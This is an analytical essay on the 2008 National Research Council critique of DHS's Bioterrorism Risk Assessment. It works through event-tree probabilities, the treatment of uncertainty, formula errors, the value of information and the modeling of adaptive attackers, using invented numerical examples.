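Washburn's account is probably the right one for the main chart. Washburn admitted to struggling with the documents and perhaps misreading something, but DHS had given the committee the same account in May 2007, with a formula that defined the ticks as the 5th and 95th percentiles of E(Y | θ) for each agent. The chart's logarithmic scale also supports this account. DHS's interdiction figures imply that the authorities stop more than a tenth of attempts in the model, so if the ticks had described actual deaths, the lower one should have been at zero, which a logarithmic scale cannot show. This argument fails if the analysts left unsuccessful attempts out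 of the calculation. Wilson and Pollock may have been describing another of the program's outputs, since it also produced risk curves.

If Washburn and DHS are right, an agent could have had a short line on the chart even if its effects were very poorly understood, because the analysts seem to have left uncertainty about the consequences out of the lines for most agents.

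## What did the 2008 review object to?

Gregory Parnell of the US Military Academy chaired the committee, which first met in August 2006 and published its final review in 2008. Two of its many objections concerned uncertainty. Alan Washburn, an outside expert who reviewed the BTRA at the committee's invitation, thought the charts showed too little uncertainty, while the committee thought the analysts had put needless uncertainty into the event tree.

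### Spreads that left out chance

Washburn objected that the lines on the BTRA's main chart left out variation due to chance, which made them too short for officials worried about rare disasters. Such an official might accept that agent 1 does more damage on average but still want to spend the money on countering agent 2, because they find even a small chance of its worst outcomes unacceptable.

Washburn expected the problem to be worst for infectious agents. DHS counted six of the 28 agents as contagious. A comparison of two invented agents shows why. An attack with either one succeeds with a probability of 0.1 or 0.5, and the analyst finds the two values equally believable. A successful attack with the first agent, a toxin, always kills 1,000 people. The second agent is contagious. Nine times out of ten, a successful attack causes an outbreak that dies out after 100 deaths, but one time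 in ten the outbreak spreads and kills 9,100, so the average is also 1,000.

| | Toxin | Contagious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths if the probability is 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Average deaths if the probability is 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| Overall probability of more than 1,000 deaths | 0 | 0.03 |

The BTRA's main chart would show identical dots and lines for these agents. Its separate ranking for high-fatality events could have shown the difference, but an official who looked only at the main chart would have had no reason to worry more about the contagious one.

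Washburn suggested that a bar chart or a simple table of averages would be enough if officials did not need the spread, and that otherwise the chart should show a spread that helps them decide well.

Washburn also doubted that the lines accurately showed even E(Y | θ). The analysts had used Latin hypercube sampling for the branch probabilities. This method is mainly a way to reduce the random error in an estimated average, and Washburn suspected that it distorted the percentiles. DHS replied that the method gives unbiased estimates of the whole distribution, though DHS had not checked whether 500 draws were enough for it to beat ordinary random sampling. DHS seems to have had the stronger argument. The committee had warned in early notes that the percentiles would be biased, but in its final review it objected only that nobody had shown this particular design to be effective.

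### Why only the average branch probabilities matter

The committee itself objected that the distributions over branch probabilities had no effect on the combined distribution of harm. The National Academies' chapter on the BTRA proves this for a single fork.

Suppose a fork has n outcomes. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i, and let fᵢ(y) be the distribution of harm if outcome i occurs. If the analyst knows all the probabilities, the distribution of harm is a weighted average:

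f(y | p) = p₁f₁(y) + p₂f₂(y) + … + pₙfₙ(y)

Now suppose the analyst does not know the probabilities and describes that ignorance with a distribution π(p). The combined distribution averages over it:

f(y) = ∫ f(y | p) π(p) dp = Σ fᵢ(y) ∫ pᵢ π(p) dp = Σ fᵢ(y) E(pᵢ)

The harm distributions fᵢ(y) do not depend on p, so the analyst can move them outside the integral. The integral that remains is, by definition, the average of pᵢ. The analyst can therefore find the combined distribution by weighting the harm distribution for each outcome by the average probability of that outcome. The result does not depend on how wide the experts' uncertainty about the probability was, or on the fact that the probabilities at a fork depend on one another because they must add up to 1.

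The invented weapon from the first section, which works with a probability θ of 0.1 or 0.5, gives a quick check:

| | No deaths | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| θ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average of the two rows | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| A single tree with θ = 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

An analyst who was certain that θ was 0.3 would get the same last row, and so would one who thought every value from 0 to 0.6 was equally likely.

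Real trees have many forks, and the probability of a scenario is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. The analyst therefore needs the average of a product, which equals the product of the averages if the uncertain probabilities at different forks are independent. Washburn stated the result for a whole tree in one line:

P(Y ≤ y) = E[P(Y ≤ y | θ)] = P(Y ≤ y | E(θ))

The first equality holds in any model, because it only represents the analyst's averaging over θ. The second requires the independence, and each branch probability must also enter a scenario's calculation only once. The BTRA met both conditions.

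Washburn added a note about the independence condition because it had confused some readers of an earlier draft. The attackers' choices at two forks can depend on each other. For example, a group that chose one agent may be more likely to attack a building, while a group that chose another may prefer the food supply. An event tree represents this by giving each agent its own fork for the next choice. The independence condition concerns the experts' doubts about the probabilities at those forks. It would fail if an error about one fork made an error about another more likely, but the BTRA's program drew the probabilities at different forks independently.

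Howard (1988) had already discussed the idea in *Uncertainty about Probability*, a decision-analysis paper that used nuclear power plant failure as its example. If someone is unsure what probability to give a single event and has no further information, logical consistency requires them to use the mean of the possible values.

The committee therefore recommended that experts give one probability for each branch rather than a distribution. The analysts could then solve one tree instead of 500, and their work would be easier to follow.

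However, the National Research Council's *Summary* goes further than the proof when it says that "the analysis would be unchanged" if the analysts used only the averages. The combined distribution and the dots on the main chart would stay the same, but each line would shrink to its dot.

### The example in Appendix C

Wilson and Pollock illustrated the result with a small tree and published the computer code. The tree has two stages, which in a similar diagram elsewhere in the review stand for the choice of an agent and then of a target. The uncertain branch probabilities follow beta distributions, a family of curves that run from 0 to 1. The first agent's probability has an average of 0.5. The first target's probability has an average of 0.8 after the first agent and 0.6 after the second. Each of the four scenarios then has its own distribution of harm, here in deaths:

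| Scenario | Average probability | Average deaths | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, first target | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 4,000 | 45 |
| First agent, second target | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 4,500 | 67 |
| Second agent, first target | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Second agent, second target | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 5,500 | 74 |

Wilson and Pollock calculated the combined distribution in four ways. First, they drew the branch probabilities, picked a scenario, drew a number of deaths, and repeated this a million times. Second, they followed the BTRA's procedure as they understood it. Third, they kept that procedure's draws of harm but replaced its 500 sets of branch probabilities with the averages in the table. Fourth, they added up the four harm distributions, weighted by 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives the exact answer in a few lines of code without simulation. The four resulting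 curves agree closely.

Wilson and Pollock did not report how much of the spread comes from chance and how much from ignorance, but the inputs in the appendix are enough to calculate the split. The remaining figures in this example are new calculations from those inputs.

The overall average is 0.4 × 4,000 + 0.1 × 4,500 + 0.3 × 5,000 + 0.2 × 5,500, or 4,650 deaths. The variance is 355,600. By the law of total variance, 290,100 of this comes from chance and 65,500, or about 18%, from ignorance. Nearly all of the variance from ignorance comes from the choice of agent. The first agent kills 4,100 people on average and the second 5,200, a difference of 1,100, and the variance of the first agent's probability is 0.05, so the choice of agent contributes 1,100² × 0.05, or 60,500. Doubt about the targets contributes the other 5,000.

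| | Average | Standard deviation | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deaths, from one set of branch probabilities to another | 4,650 | 256 | about 4,230 to 5,070 |
| Deaths in an attack | 4,650 | 596 | about 3,950 to 5,550 |

A chart drawn in the BTRA's way would illustrate Washburn's complaint. It would show the band from 4,230 to 5,070, which is about half as long as the other band. In roughly six attacks in ten, the death toll would fall outside this shorter band, because it misses almost every outcome near 4,000 and near 5,500.

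The same table illustrates the committee's point. If the experts became certain that every branch probability equaled its current average, the band from 4,230 to 5,070 would shrink to a point at 4,650. The band from 3,950 to 5,550 would not change, so readers could not use it to tell how sure the experts had been.

### How the two objections fit together

Washburn made both objections, and the main suggestion in the memorandum was to abandon the distributions over branch probabilities. The objections are compatible, because analysts can put a single average probability on every branch and then plot the percentiles of the deaths themselves. In the example, this would make the lines on the chart longer, even though it removes an input.

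Such a chart would show the combined distribution, with chance and ignorance merged. The committee accepted this and acknowledged that its simplification would lose the family of risk curves. But it found that no analysis in the 2006 assessment, and no improvement it recommended, could make meaningful use of anything in the family beyond its average. This fits the committee's position in its National Academies glossary that, whatever philosophers may think about kinds of uncertainty, all uncertainty must eventually be expressed as probabilities for making decisions. DHS agreed with the mathematics of Appendix C but replied that single probabilities would grossly overstate its confidence in the results.

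Washburn also had practical reasons for preferring a single probability on each branch of the tree to a distribution. Experts dislike giving a definite probability, but they are probably no more comfortable choosing the two parameters of a beta distribution. Standard decision-tree software would work with single probabilities, and most decision theory textbooks do not discuss epistemic uncertainty.

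It was also unclear what some of the experts' numbers meant. The attackers' choice of agent appeared at 32 forks with 28 branches each, or 896 branches in all. DHS did not want to ask about every branch, so experts gave each agent one "input regarding known preferences of terrorists", and the analysts scaled these inputs to fit each fork. Washburn would have taken the phrase to mean the probability that attackers choose the agent, but feared that other experts would read it differently. The analysts then adjusted the inputs with formulas that accounted for lethality and other factors. An expert who had already considered lethality might wonder whether to change the input so that the adjusted number would be right. A distribution around an expert's estimate is of little use if the expert doesn't know which quantity to estimate.

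### Normalised results

The committee objected more strongly to the normalisation of the main chart, which showed shares of the total risk instead of deaths. In an example from the National Academies, the United States invents a biological alarm as small and cheap as a smoke detector, connects the alarms to networks, teaches people to shelter indoors when one sounds, and imposes quarantines without delay. Together these measures cut the expected harm from every agent to a third of its previous level. The normalised results in the BTRA would not change, because the total would fall by the same proportion.

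The committee wanted officials to have some sense of the magnitude of the risks, though it did not expect precise estimates. It considered the normalised results essentially useless for managing risk. This is a serious fault in a chart meant to guide spending, but fixing it required little change to the model. The analysts still had the total, and DHS described leaving out the division by it as a "push of a button" change.

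The committee also wanted the chart to show each agent's probability of selection next to its risk. Readers could not see that three of the 28 agents together accounted for about 80% of the probability of selection. Without these probabilities, a reader cannot tell whether an agent ranks high because it would kill many people or because the experts expect attackers to choose it. Ranking agents one at a time can also obscure the value of a cheap measure that works against several contagious diseases, which may be the best purchase available even if none of those diseases is near the top of the list. Washburn made the same point.

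### The formula for repeated attacks

The clearest mathematical error concerned groups that attack more than once. In the BTRA, a group that had succeeded could keep attacking until one attempt failed. If each further attack succeeds with probability q, the average number of successes, including the first, is 1/(1 − q), but the 2006 report gave 1 + q/(1 + q)². Committee members tested this formula with q = 1 on a visit to Battelle in October 2006. Attackers who never fail should succeed infinitely often, but the formula gives 1.25. A 2007 briefing document gave a new formula, 1 + q/(1 − q)², which was also wrong. For q = 0.9, the correct answer is 10, while the 2006 formula gives 1.25 and the 2007 formula gives 91.

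The committee chose 0.9 only as an illustration. DHS said that the formula in the report was a typing error and that the calculations used the other formula. The average q in the assessment was 0.64 for weapons made in the United States and 0.56 for those made abroad, so the calculations overstated the number of attacks by factors of about 2.1 and 1.7. DHS added that the overstatement did not affect the published results, because the same factor applied to every agent and cancelled out in the normalisation.

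That may not be quite right. In the committee's table of the tree, the potential for repeated attacks depends on the first stage, which represents the group and how often it attacks. The choice of target also depends on that stage, and the choice of agent depends on the target. Agents that appeal to groups likely to attack repeatedly could therefore have gained slightly relative to the others. The distortion between any two agents could hardly have exceeded a factor of two, which is small on a logarithmic chart but perhaps enough to reverse the order of two agents ranked next to each other.

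The committee also objected to the treatment of chance. It understood the analysts to have multiplied the deaths from one attack by the expected number of attacks, which gives the right average but the wrong spread. DHS replied that it had multiplied the frequency of attacks and left the deaths per attack unchanged. The committee wanted the stage dealing with multiple attacks removed in any case, because the country would change its defences after a first attack and analysts would have to re-estimate every probability in the tree.

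### The verdict

The National Research Council committee concluded unanimously that the BTRA "should not be used as a basis for decision making" until DHS corrected the assessment's deficiencies. The committee also advised against extending the BTRA to chemical and radioactive weapons, and called for an independent panel of senior technical advisers to oversee the corrections.

The 2008 review was much harsher than the committee's first opinion. According to the National Research Council's *Reprinted Interim Report* (2007), the method seemed mostly consistent with accepted practice in fields such as reactor safety. The committee wrote that after two days of briefings, and it attributed its change of mind largely to reading the classified report afterwards. DHS objected that the chair and one other member had received copies of the classified report in October 2006, before the interim report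 came out.

In the draft that DHS saw in January 2008, the committee based its verdict on mathematical errors and other weaknesses, and on four of its recommendations. These were to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who respond to defences, to stop normalising, to simplify the model of how diseases spread, and to count losses other than deaths and illness. The first addressed the committee's most fundamental objection. The advice to use single probabilities was not among the four, so the dispute over branch probabilities does not seem to have decided the verdict. The published version drops the list and refers to the recommendations in general.

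According to the summary, mathematical and statistical mistakes also "have corrupted results". DHS admitted only the error about repeated attacks. That error caused an overestimate of about a factor of two, which mostly cancels out, so it is weak support for such a strong phrase. The objections to the chart do not depend on this claim. Officials could not tell from the lines how bad an attack might be, or from the dots how many people were at risk.

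Five of the committee's members, including Parnell and Wilson, defended the verdict later that year in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008). They argued that the disease models needed inputs for which no data existed, even for anthrax, and so created an illusion of precision. They added that DHS's 2008 update contained a number of refinements but nothing that would change the committee's findings.

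## When is a single best-estimate probability enough?

The committee wanted experts to assign a single probability to each branch of the BTRA's event tree, while DHS insisted on distributions. The committee was largely right when it comes to forecasting the harm from one attack, because the average of each distribution usually gives the same forecast as the whole distribution. The average is not enough if several steps or several attacks depend on the same unknown, if a safety rule depends on how sure the analyst is, or if the decision can wait for better evidence.

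The "best estimate" also has to be the average. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the probability of success is 0.1 and sees a 10% chance that it is 0.9. The average is 0.18, so using the most likely value, 0.1, would underestimate the probability by almost half.

### How DHS defended the distributions

In its reply to the committee's January 2008 draft, DHS argued that without the distributions, leaders would have accepted a ranking of the agents from "1 to N" as sound, though DHS thought the experts were far too unsure of the probabilities to justify one. It also accused the committee of inconsistency, since the draft said elsewhere that analysts must tell decision makers clearly how uncertain the probabilities of terrorism are.

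The worry about rankings was reasonable. In May 2008, DHS sponsored a symposium on bioterrorism risk for 29 specialists from eight countries. Sandia National Laboratories (2008), which hosted it, recorded a warning that decision makers tend to put all the money into the top-ranked risk, even if the third is an emerging threat that needs immediate attention. It also recorded advice to rate risks rather than rank them. Participants complained that decision makers want guidance with no uncertainty.

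However, distributions help with this problem only if analysts use them to check the ranking. Suppose the hypothetical weapon from the first section kills an average of 28 people if θ is 0.1 and 140 if θ is 0.5, with both values equally likely, and a second weapon is known to kill an average of 70. The first weapon ranks higher because its overall average is 84, but there is a 50% chance that the second is worse. The committee's method would not reveal this. DHS could have counted how often each agent outranked another across its 500 sampled trees, but the count would have made the ranking look more certain than it was, because the analysts had mostly left uncertainty about the consequences out of the trees.

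The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone had used the family of risk curves. DHS quotes the draft of Appendix C as saying that no analysis in the 2006 BTRA used the additional information in the family. DHS answered that the assessment's first key finding was based on the family of curves in the first results figure. Another 83 pages of agent-by-agent analysis relied on risk curves.

In the published appendix, Wilson and Pollock write instead that no analysis "can make meaningful use" of the family of curves beyond its average. This is a judgement about the curves' value, whereas the draft had made a claim about the BTRA's contents. DHS seems to have been right about the contents. It is harder to say who was right about the value, because DHS says only that the figure supported "several striking conclusions", without naming them. The average curves would have been enough to conclude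 which agents could cause the most deaths, but any conclusion about how well the analysts knew those risks would have needed the whole family.

DHS also pointed out that solving the entire tree took only minutes and that the consequence models used most of the computing time. The committee's argument that single probabilities would save computation was therefore weak. Its better arguments were that single probabilities would make the assessment easier to explain and require less of the experts.

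### Steps that share an unknown

For an attack with several steps, the committee's result holds only if each branch probability appears no more than once in a scenario and the analyst's uncertainties about different branch points are independent.

Suppose an attack needs two steps, and both succeed with the same unknown probability p because they depend on the skill of the same technician. The analyst knows nothing about the technician and considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average of p is 1/2, so an analyst who multiplies averages gets 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. The correct probability that both steps succeed is the average of p²:

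E[p²] = ∫₀¹ p² dp = 1/3

The error equals the variance of p, which is 1/12:

E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p) = 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3

Success at the first step is evidence of skill, so it raises the probability of success at the second from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability of success at both steps is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

The error grows quickly with the number of steps:

| Steps that share p | Product of the averages | Correct probability | Understated by a factor of |
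|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 93 |

This could have mattered for the BTRA. According to the National Academies' chapter on the assessment, the authorities could interdict an attack at four stages: while the group acquired the agent, produced it, transported it or released it. Experts who overestimated the authorities' ability to uncover plots would probably have overestimated it at all four. Because the BTRA's program treated the experts' uncertainty about each stage as independent, sampling 500 trees from its distributions would on average have given the same wrong answer as a single tree that used the average probabilities. Wilson and Pollock could not have found this problem with their example in Appendix C, because they also drew their branch probabilities independently.

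The table assumes total ignorance, which exaggerates the effect. If the attackers' chance of escaping detection at each of the four stages is either 0.7 or 0.9, with equal probability, the correct chance of escaping all four is 45%, while multiplying the averages gives 41%. Few people would redesign an assessment because of a difference that small. Multiplying the averages can also overestimate the probability. If a larger group is more skilled but easier to detect, uncertainty about its size might give a probability of p at one step and 1 − p at another. With total ignorance of p, the correct probability of getting through both is then 1/6 instead of 1/4.

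A tree with single probabilities can give the right answer if the experts choose the numbers correctly. In the two-step example, they would put 1/2 on the first step and 2/3 on the second. An event tree needs conditional probabilities like these, since each branch probability should take account of everything that has already happened on the path. But the experts would have to work out how much each success should change their view of the attackers, and the easiest way to do that is to write down a distribution for p. So they may still need to think about a distribution even if they follow the committee's advice and don't report one.

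The BTRA's adjustment for repeated attacks may also have violated the conditions. The correct formula for the average number of successes, 1/(1 − q), is not linear in q, the chance that each further attack succeeds. DHS's average q of 0.64 for weapons made in the United States gives 2.8 successes. But if q were equally likely to be 0.40 or 0.88, its average would still be 0.64, and the average number of successes would be 5.0. The committee wanted this stage removed from the tree, which would also have avoided the problem.

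### Several attacks with the same unknown

Averages can also fail when each attack meets the conditions on its own. Suppose ten groups each build the invented weapon once, all following the same published design, so that all ten weapons have the same unknown θ.

| Ten attempts | θ is 0.1 or 0.5 for all ten | θ is known to be 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of working weapons | 3 | 3 |
| Probability that none works | 17% | 3% |
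| Probability that at least eight work | 2.7% | 0.16% |

An analyst who needs only the expected number of working weapons can use the single probability of 0.3, but that figure would mislead a hospital preparing for the worst plausible year, because it understates the chance of eight or more working weapons by a factor of about 17. The ten-attempt worlds in the second section differed for the same reason, but more extremely.

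### Safety rules that ask for confidence

A single probability is not enough when a rule specifies how sure analysts must be. Suppose a regulator will let a city go without extra defences only if analysts are at least 90% sure that an attempted attack has less than an 8% chance of killing more than 100 people. For the invented weapon, that chance is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, so the average is 6%. The city fails, because the analyst is only 50% sure that the chance is below 8%. An analyst who had only the average might mistakenly tell the regulator that the city passes. Kaplan and Garrick's curves, which they labelled by confidence, give the information that such a rule requires.

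However, a rule of this kind can lead to odd choices. Suppose analysts are certain that an attack has an 8.5% chance of killing more than 100 people with defence A. With defence B, the chance is 1% if the defence works as designed and 100% if it has a hidden flaw, and the analysts are 92% sure it has none. The regulator would reject A and approve B, even though the overall chance is higher with B, at about 8.9%. The rule ignores how high the chance is if B has the flaw. Its main advantage is that it gives people a reason to study a poorly understood defence before relying on it.

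### Decisions that can wait

If an official can learn something before acting, it matters how unsure the analyst is. Suppose attackers will try each of the two weapons from the ranking example once, and the official can pay for complete protection against only one.

If the official has to choose at once, the averages are enough. Protection against the first weapon saves 84 lives on average and protection against the second saves 70. If a study could reveal θ before the choice, the official could use the result to decide. If θ is 0.5, the official should protect people from the first weapon, which saves 140 lives on average. If θ is 0.1, the official should protect them from the second, which saves 70. The average of these is 105, which is 21 more than choosing at once saves. If everyone already knew that θ was 0.3, the averages would still be 84 and 70, but a study of θ would save no additional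 lives.

The National Research Council's 2010 review of risk analysis at DHS calls this gain the expected value of perfect information about a particular quantity. Most studies, such as a single test of the first weapon, leave some doubt, and the review calls their value the expected value of sample information. If the weapon works in the test, its expected toll rises from 84 to 121. If it fails, its expected toll falls to 68, and the official should switch to the second weapon. But the second weapon's expected toll is 70, only 2 higher, so the switch gains little, and on average the test saves only 1.4 lives.

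According to the review, a study is worthwhile only if its results could change the decision and the expected gain exceeds the cost. If the second weapon killed 60 people on average instead of 70, the official would protect people from the first weapon whether the test succeeded or failed, so the single test would be worthless. A study that revealed θ exactly would still save 16 lives. An analyst cannot calculate any of these values from the average of θ alone.

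### What a decision theorist would accept and reject

A decision theorist who maximises expected utility scores each outcome by how good or bad it is, then chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average. For a single choice that nobody can revise, such a theorist would agree with the committee, because two options that give the same outcomes the same probabilities have the same expected utility, however much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. The committee doubted that later analyses would need the family of risk curves, partly because it expected DHS to add utility functions to the BTRA.

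The same reasoning applies if officials care much more about rare disasters than about average harm. For example, they might count 1,000 deaths as fifty times as bad as 100. To compare options, the theorist would then need the whole combined distribution of deaths, not just the average. But the theorist still wouldn't need to know how much of the spread came from chance and how much from ignorance.

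The theorist would reject DHS's charge that the committee wanted to "ignore all epistemic uncertainty". The average of 0.3 for the invented weapon already includes the possibility that θ is 0.5. The average leaves out how far apart the possible values are, but that spread does not affect the best choice if the official has to act at once.

But the theorist would also reject the committee's claim that the family of curves had no meaningful use. The presidential directive behind the BTRA called for assessments to guide spending on research, and research is valuable only when the answer is still uncertain. The committee's claim is easier to defend for the 2006 curves, because they differed mainly due to doubts about what attackers would choose and whether the authorities would stop them, rather than about infectious doses and other quantities that laboratories could have studied. Those differences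 might have been informative to intelligence agencies, but were a poor guide to laboratory research.

### Later reports from the Academies

Two years after the committee's review, the National Research Council's 2010 review called the ability to distinguish variability from lack of knowledge "a key element" of treating uncertainty well. This does not contradict the committee's proof, which is about the harm from one attack. The 2010 review counts events over 20 years that share one unknown annual probability, so the spread of the count depends on how unsure the analyst is of that probability. The 2010 review adds that homeland security analysts will rarely be certain of such a probability, and that their uncertainty is often about as large as the estimate itself.

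The 2010 review also suggests that research can be valuable because it settles disagreements. Suppose two agencies have best estimates of 0.2 and 0.4 for the same probability. A few tests might bring them together if both are very unsure, but even a large study might not if each is nearly certain. The two best estimates alone don't show how sure the agencies are.

In their 2023 report on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, the National Academies write that the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is "not just philosophical" and matters for decisions. The committee's 2008 glossary was more dismissive of it. Both documents accept that analysts can use probability for both chance and ignorance, but the 2023 report also covers what an official should do next. The National Academies advise considering waiting for research or intelligence only if there is time and the cost is not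 prohibitive. They also warn that pressure to reduce uncertainty can lead to "catastrophic misinformation". Analysts who have to give one number for every branch may feel some of that pressure, although a distribution can be falsely precise too.

### Later editions of the BTRA

DHS was already preparing the next edition while the committee worked. In a talk to industry, *WMD Terrorism Risk Assessment in DHS Science & Technology*, Steven Bennett of DHS (2008) said that the 2008 edition was scheduled for January 31 of that year and that DHS had to give the White House an update every two years. DHS was also building similar assessments for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so that officials could compare all four kinds of threat.

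According to Sandia National Laboratories' record of the symposium, the 2008 edition covered 38 human pathogens and five livestock pathogens, compared with 28 agents in 2006, and its event tree had 16 events. The probabilities came mainly from the intelligence community, whereas most of the experts in 2006 had worked for Battelle. Bennett told the symposium that characterising uncertainty and conveying it to decision makers were among the hardest parts of the assessment.

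In October 2008, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in future editions. The fullest public account of what followed is *Federal Efforts to Develop Biological Threat Awareness* (2017), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. DHS produced another full edition in 2010, but only a series of limited reports in 2012. Managers then told the staff to deal with the criticisms before producing another full edition, and BTRA 5.0 did not appear until May 2017.

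DHS officials told GAO that they had acted on all of the committee's 13 recommendations except the one to replace the distributions with single probabilities. DHS reviewed that recommendation, decided it required no action, and kept collecting information about how confident the experts were. GAO did not check whether DHS's changes satisfied the other 12.

BTRA 5.0 also recorded whether each input came from official reporting or from an expert's opinion. This seems an improvement on 2006, when a formula supplied much of the spread. But only 15 experts took part, and staff at the DHS laboratory that studies biological threats said they wanted more experts.

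Outsiders cannot judge how much the distributions affected the results. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment*, a federal comparison of many kinds of disaster, used estimates from a 2011 assessment that included the BTRA. A public draft, *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), says that the estimates of likelihood and deaths are secret. It still refers readers to the committee's 2008 critical review of the method, which it calls "somewhat dated".

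By 2017, DHS had at least found a clearer use for information about what it didn't know, which was to help choose laboratory research. Its staff had built a tool that scores each unknown quantity for each agent, such as how quickly the agent decays in food. The score combines the estimated likelihood and consequences of an attack, how strongly the quantity affects the results, and how confident the staff are in the data. Officials told GAO that such research had improved the BTRA's data on eight agents since 2010.

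A study may not be worth its cost despite a high score, at least by the standard of the 2010 review. The decay rate of an agent in food might be very uncertain and greatly affect the estimated number of deaths. But measuring it would not help officials decide what to buy if they would choose the same vaccines and detectors whatever the rate.

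## Is an attacker's choice random or only unknown to the defender?

Experiments can show how quickly an agent decays in food, but not which agent a terrorist group will choose. The BTRA's event tree nevertheless included branch probabilities for the attackers' choices, just as it did for whether the authorities would uncover a plot.

An attacker's choice fits neither the aleatory nor the epistemic category well. It differs from a roll of the dice because attackers have reasons for what they do and may know things that the defender does not. It also differs from an ordinary unknown parameter, such as the infectious dose of an agent, which stays the same while scientists study it. Attackers may not have decided yet, in which case there is no decision for a spy to discover, and they may change their plans when they see new defences.

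Some choices really are random. If a guard can watch only one of two doors, an attacker who always uses the left door will sooner or later meet the guard there, so tossing a coin is safer. Before the toss, even a spy who knew everything about the attacker could not predict the door with more than 50% accuracy.

Attackers can also exploit what an analyst has labelled as chance. The invented weapon from the first section kills 84 people on average, partly because the wind blows towards the crowd only a fifth of the time. If the group can wait for that wind, the average rises to 300. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who strikes only on days when the probability of success is above some threshold. A patient attacker sets a high threshold and succeeds more often than an impatient one, so nobody can estimate how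 likely an attack is to succeed without assuming something about the attacker's patience. (Gerald Brown was a member of the committee that reviewed the BTRA.)

### Attackers who know which routes work

Suppose attackers can reach a target by several routes. Each route gives them either a 90% or 10% chance of success. The defender thinks the two values are equally likely for each route and that learning about one route would reveal nothing about the others.

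Suppose each route independently has a 50% chance of being good, and attacks succeed 90% of the time on good routes and 10% of the time on bad ones. An attacker who picks a route without knowing which are good succeeds half the time. If there are two routes and the attacker knows which are good, the probability of success rises to 70% (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), because there is a 75% chance that at least one is good. With ten routes, at least one is almost certain to be good, so the probability is almost 90%.

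| Number of routes | Attacker picks blindly | Attacker knows which routes are good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 89.9% |

A defender who averages over their uncertainty gives every route a 50% chance of success, and so gives the whole attack a 50% chance however many routes there are. This understates the risk from an informed attacker. If θᵢ is the probability of success on route i, an attacker who knows no more than the defender can only choose the route with the highest expected probability, which gives a chance of success of max E[θᵢ]. An attacker who knows each θᵢ chooses the highest, so the defender should expect a chance of success of E[max θᵢ], which is never smaller.

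The committee's proof that only the average branch probabilities matter does not cover this case, because an informed attacker's choice at one fork depends on the true probability of success at the next. Experts could still get the right answer for two routes by assigning success a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5, but only if they considered what the attackers know.

The mistake can also lead to bad decisions about defences. Suppose the defender can close one of two routes. Against informed attackers, this cuts the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 50%. A defender judging by the averages would think it pointless, because the attackers would use the other route and still succeed half the time. With ten routes, closing one achieves almost nothing against either kind of attacker.

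Information helps attackers only if the routes differ. If every route depends on the same lock, so that either all are good or none are, informed attackers succeed half the time, the same as uninformed ones. Attackers can also be wrong. If someone tricks them into always choosing the worse of two routes, they succeed only 30% of the time.

### The committee's case for calculating attackers' choices

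In the National Academies chapter on the BTRA, the committee objected to having experts supply the probabilities of attackers' choices. It wrote that for a problem this complex, these probabilities "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". An expert who estimates how likely attackers are to choose an agent has to consider every later step of the attack, and the committee saw no evidence that the BTRA's experts had done so. It also objected that the probabilities were static. If scientists discovered that an agent was far more effective than previously thought, the BTRA's estimate of the harm would change, but the probability that attackers would use that agent would not. This criticism may be slightly unfair, since the analysts adjusted the experts' inputs for lethality.

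Parnell and colleagues used the attacks of September 11, 2001 as an illustration. Experts would have thought al-Qaeda unlikely to choose the World Trade Center as its target and planes as its weapon, and multiplying those low probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The illustration is weaker than it seems, because a risk assessment adds up the risks from a great many such unlikely plots. A model in which attackers choose the most damaging plot would have predicted the attacks only if analysts had already thought of that plot and rated it more damaging than the alternatives.

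The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* sets out three ways to calculate what attackers would do:

- **A decision tree.** This keeps much of the BTRA's event tree but removes the experts' probabilities from the attackers' forks. At each of these forks, the attackers take the branch with the highest expected damage.
- **An optimisation in three stages.** The defender invests in defences, the attackers see them and choose the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever it has bought. For example, the defender might buy 100 million doses of one of two anthrax vaccines, and could later distribute only that one. The attackers can divide their effort among several attacks, and the calculation gives the shares, which serve as probabilities.
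- **Simulated games.** The analysts draw many possible tables of payoffs, solve the game for each table, and count how often each choice is the best one.

The committee also suggested checking scenarios by having people play the part of the attackers.

In the example with two routes, a decision tree that used the defender's averages would still give a 50% chance of success, because the modeled attackers would know only what the defender knows. Simulated games can give the correct 70% if the analysts draw the quality of each route and let the attackers see it before they choose. This requires a distribution over each route's probability of success, so the committee's advice to replace distributions with averages fits poorly with its advice to model intelligent attackers, at least when the attackers know more than the defender.

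### How an estimate can mislead the defender

Brown and Cox also argue that an estimate can become wrong because attackers learn of it. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attackers see the ranking. They avoid the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because these seem too likely to fail. They choose the attack in the middle, so the attack the experts ranked first does not happen. If the attackers instead don't know what would work and copy whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, the experts' first choice is always right, even if they picked it at random.

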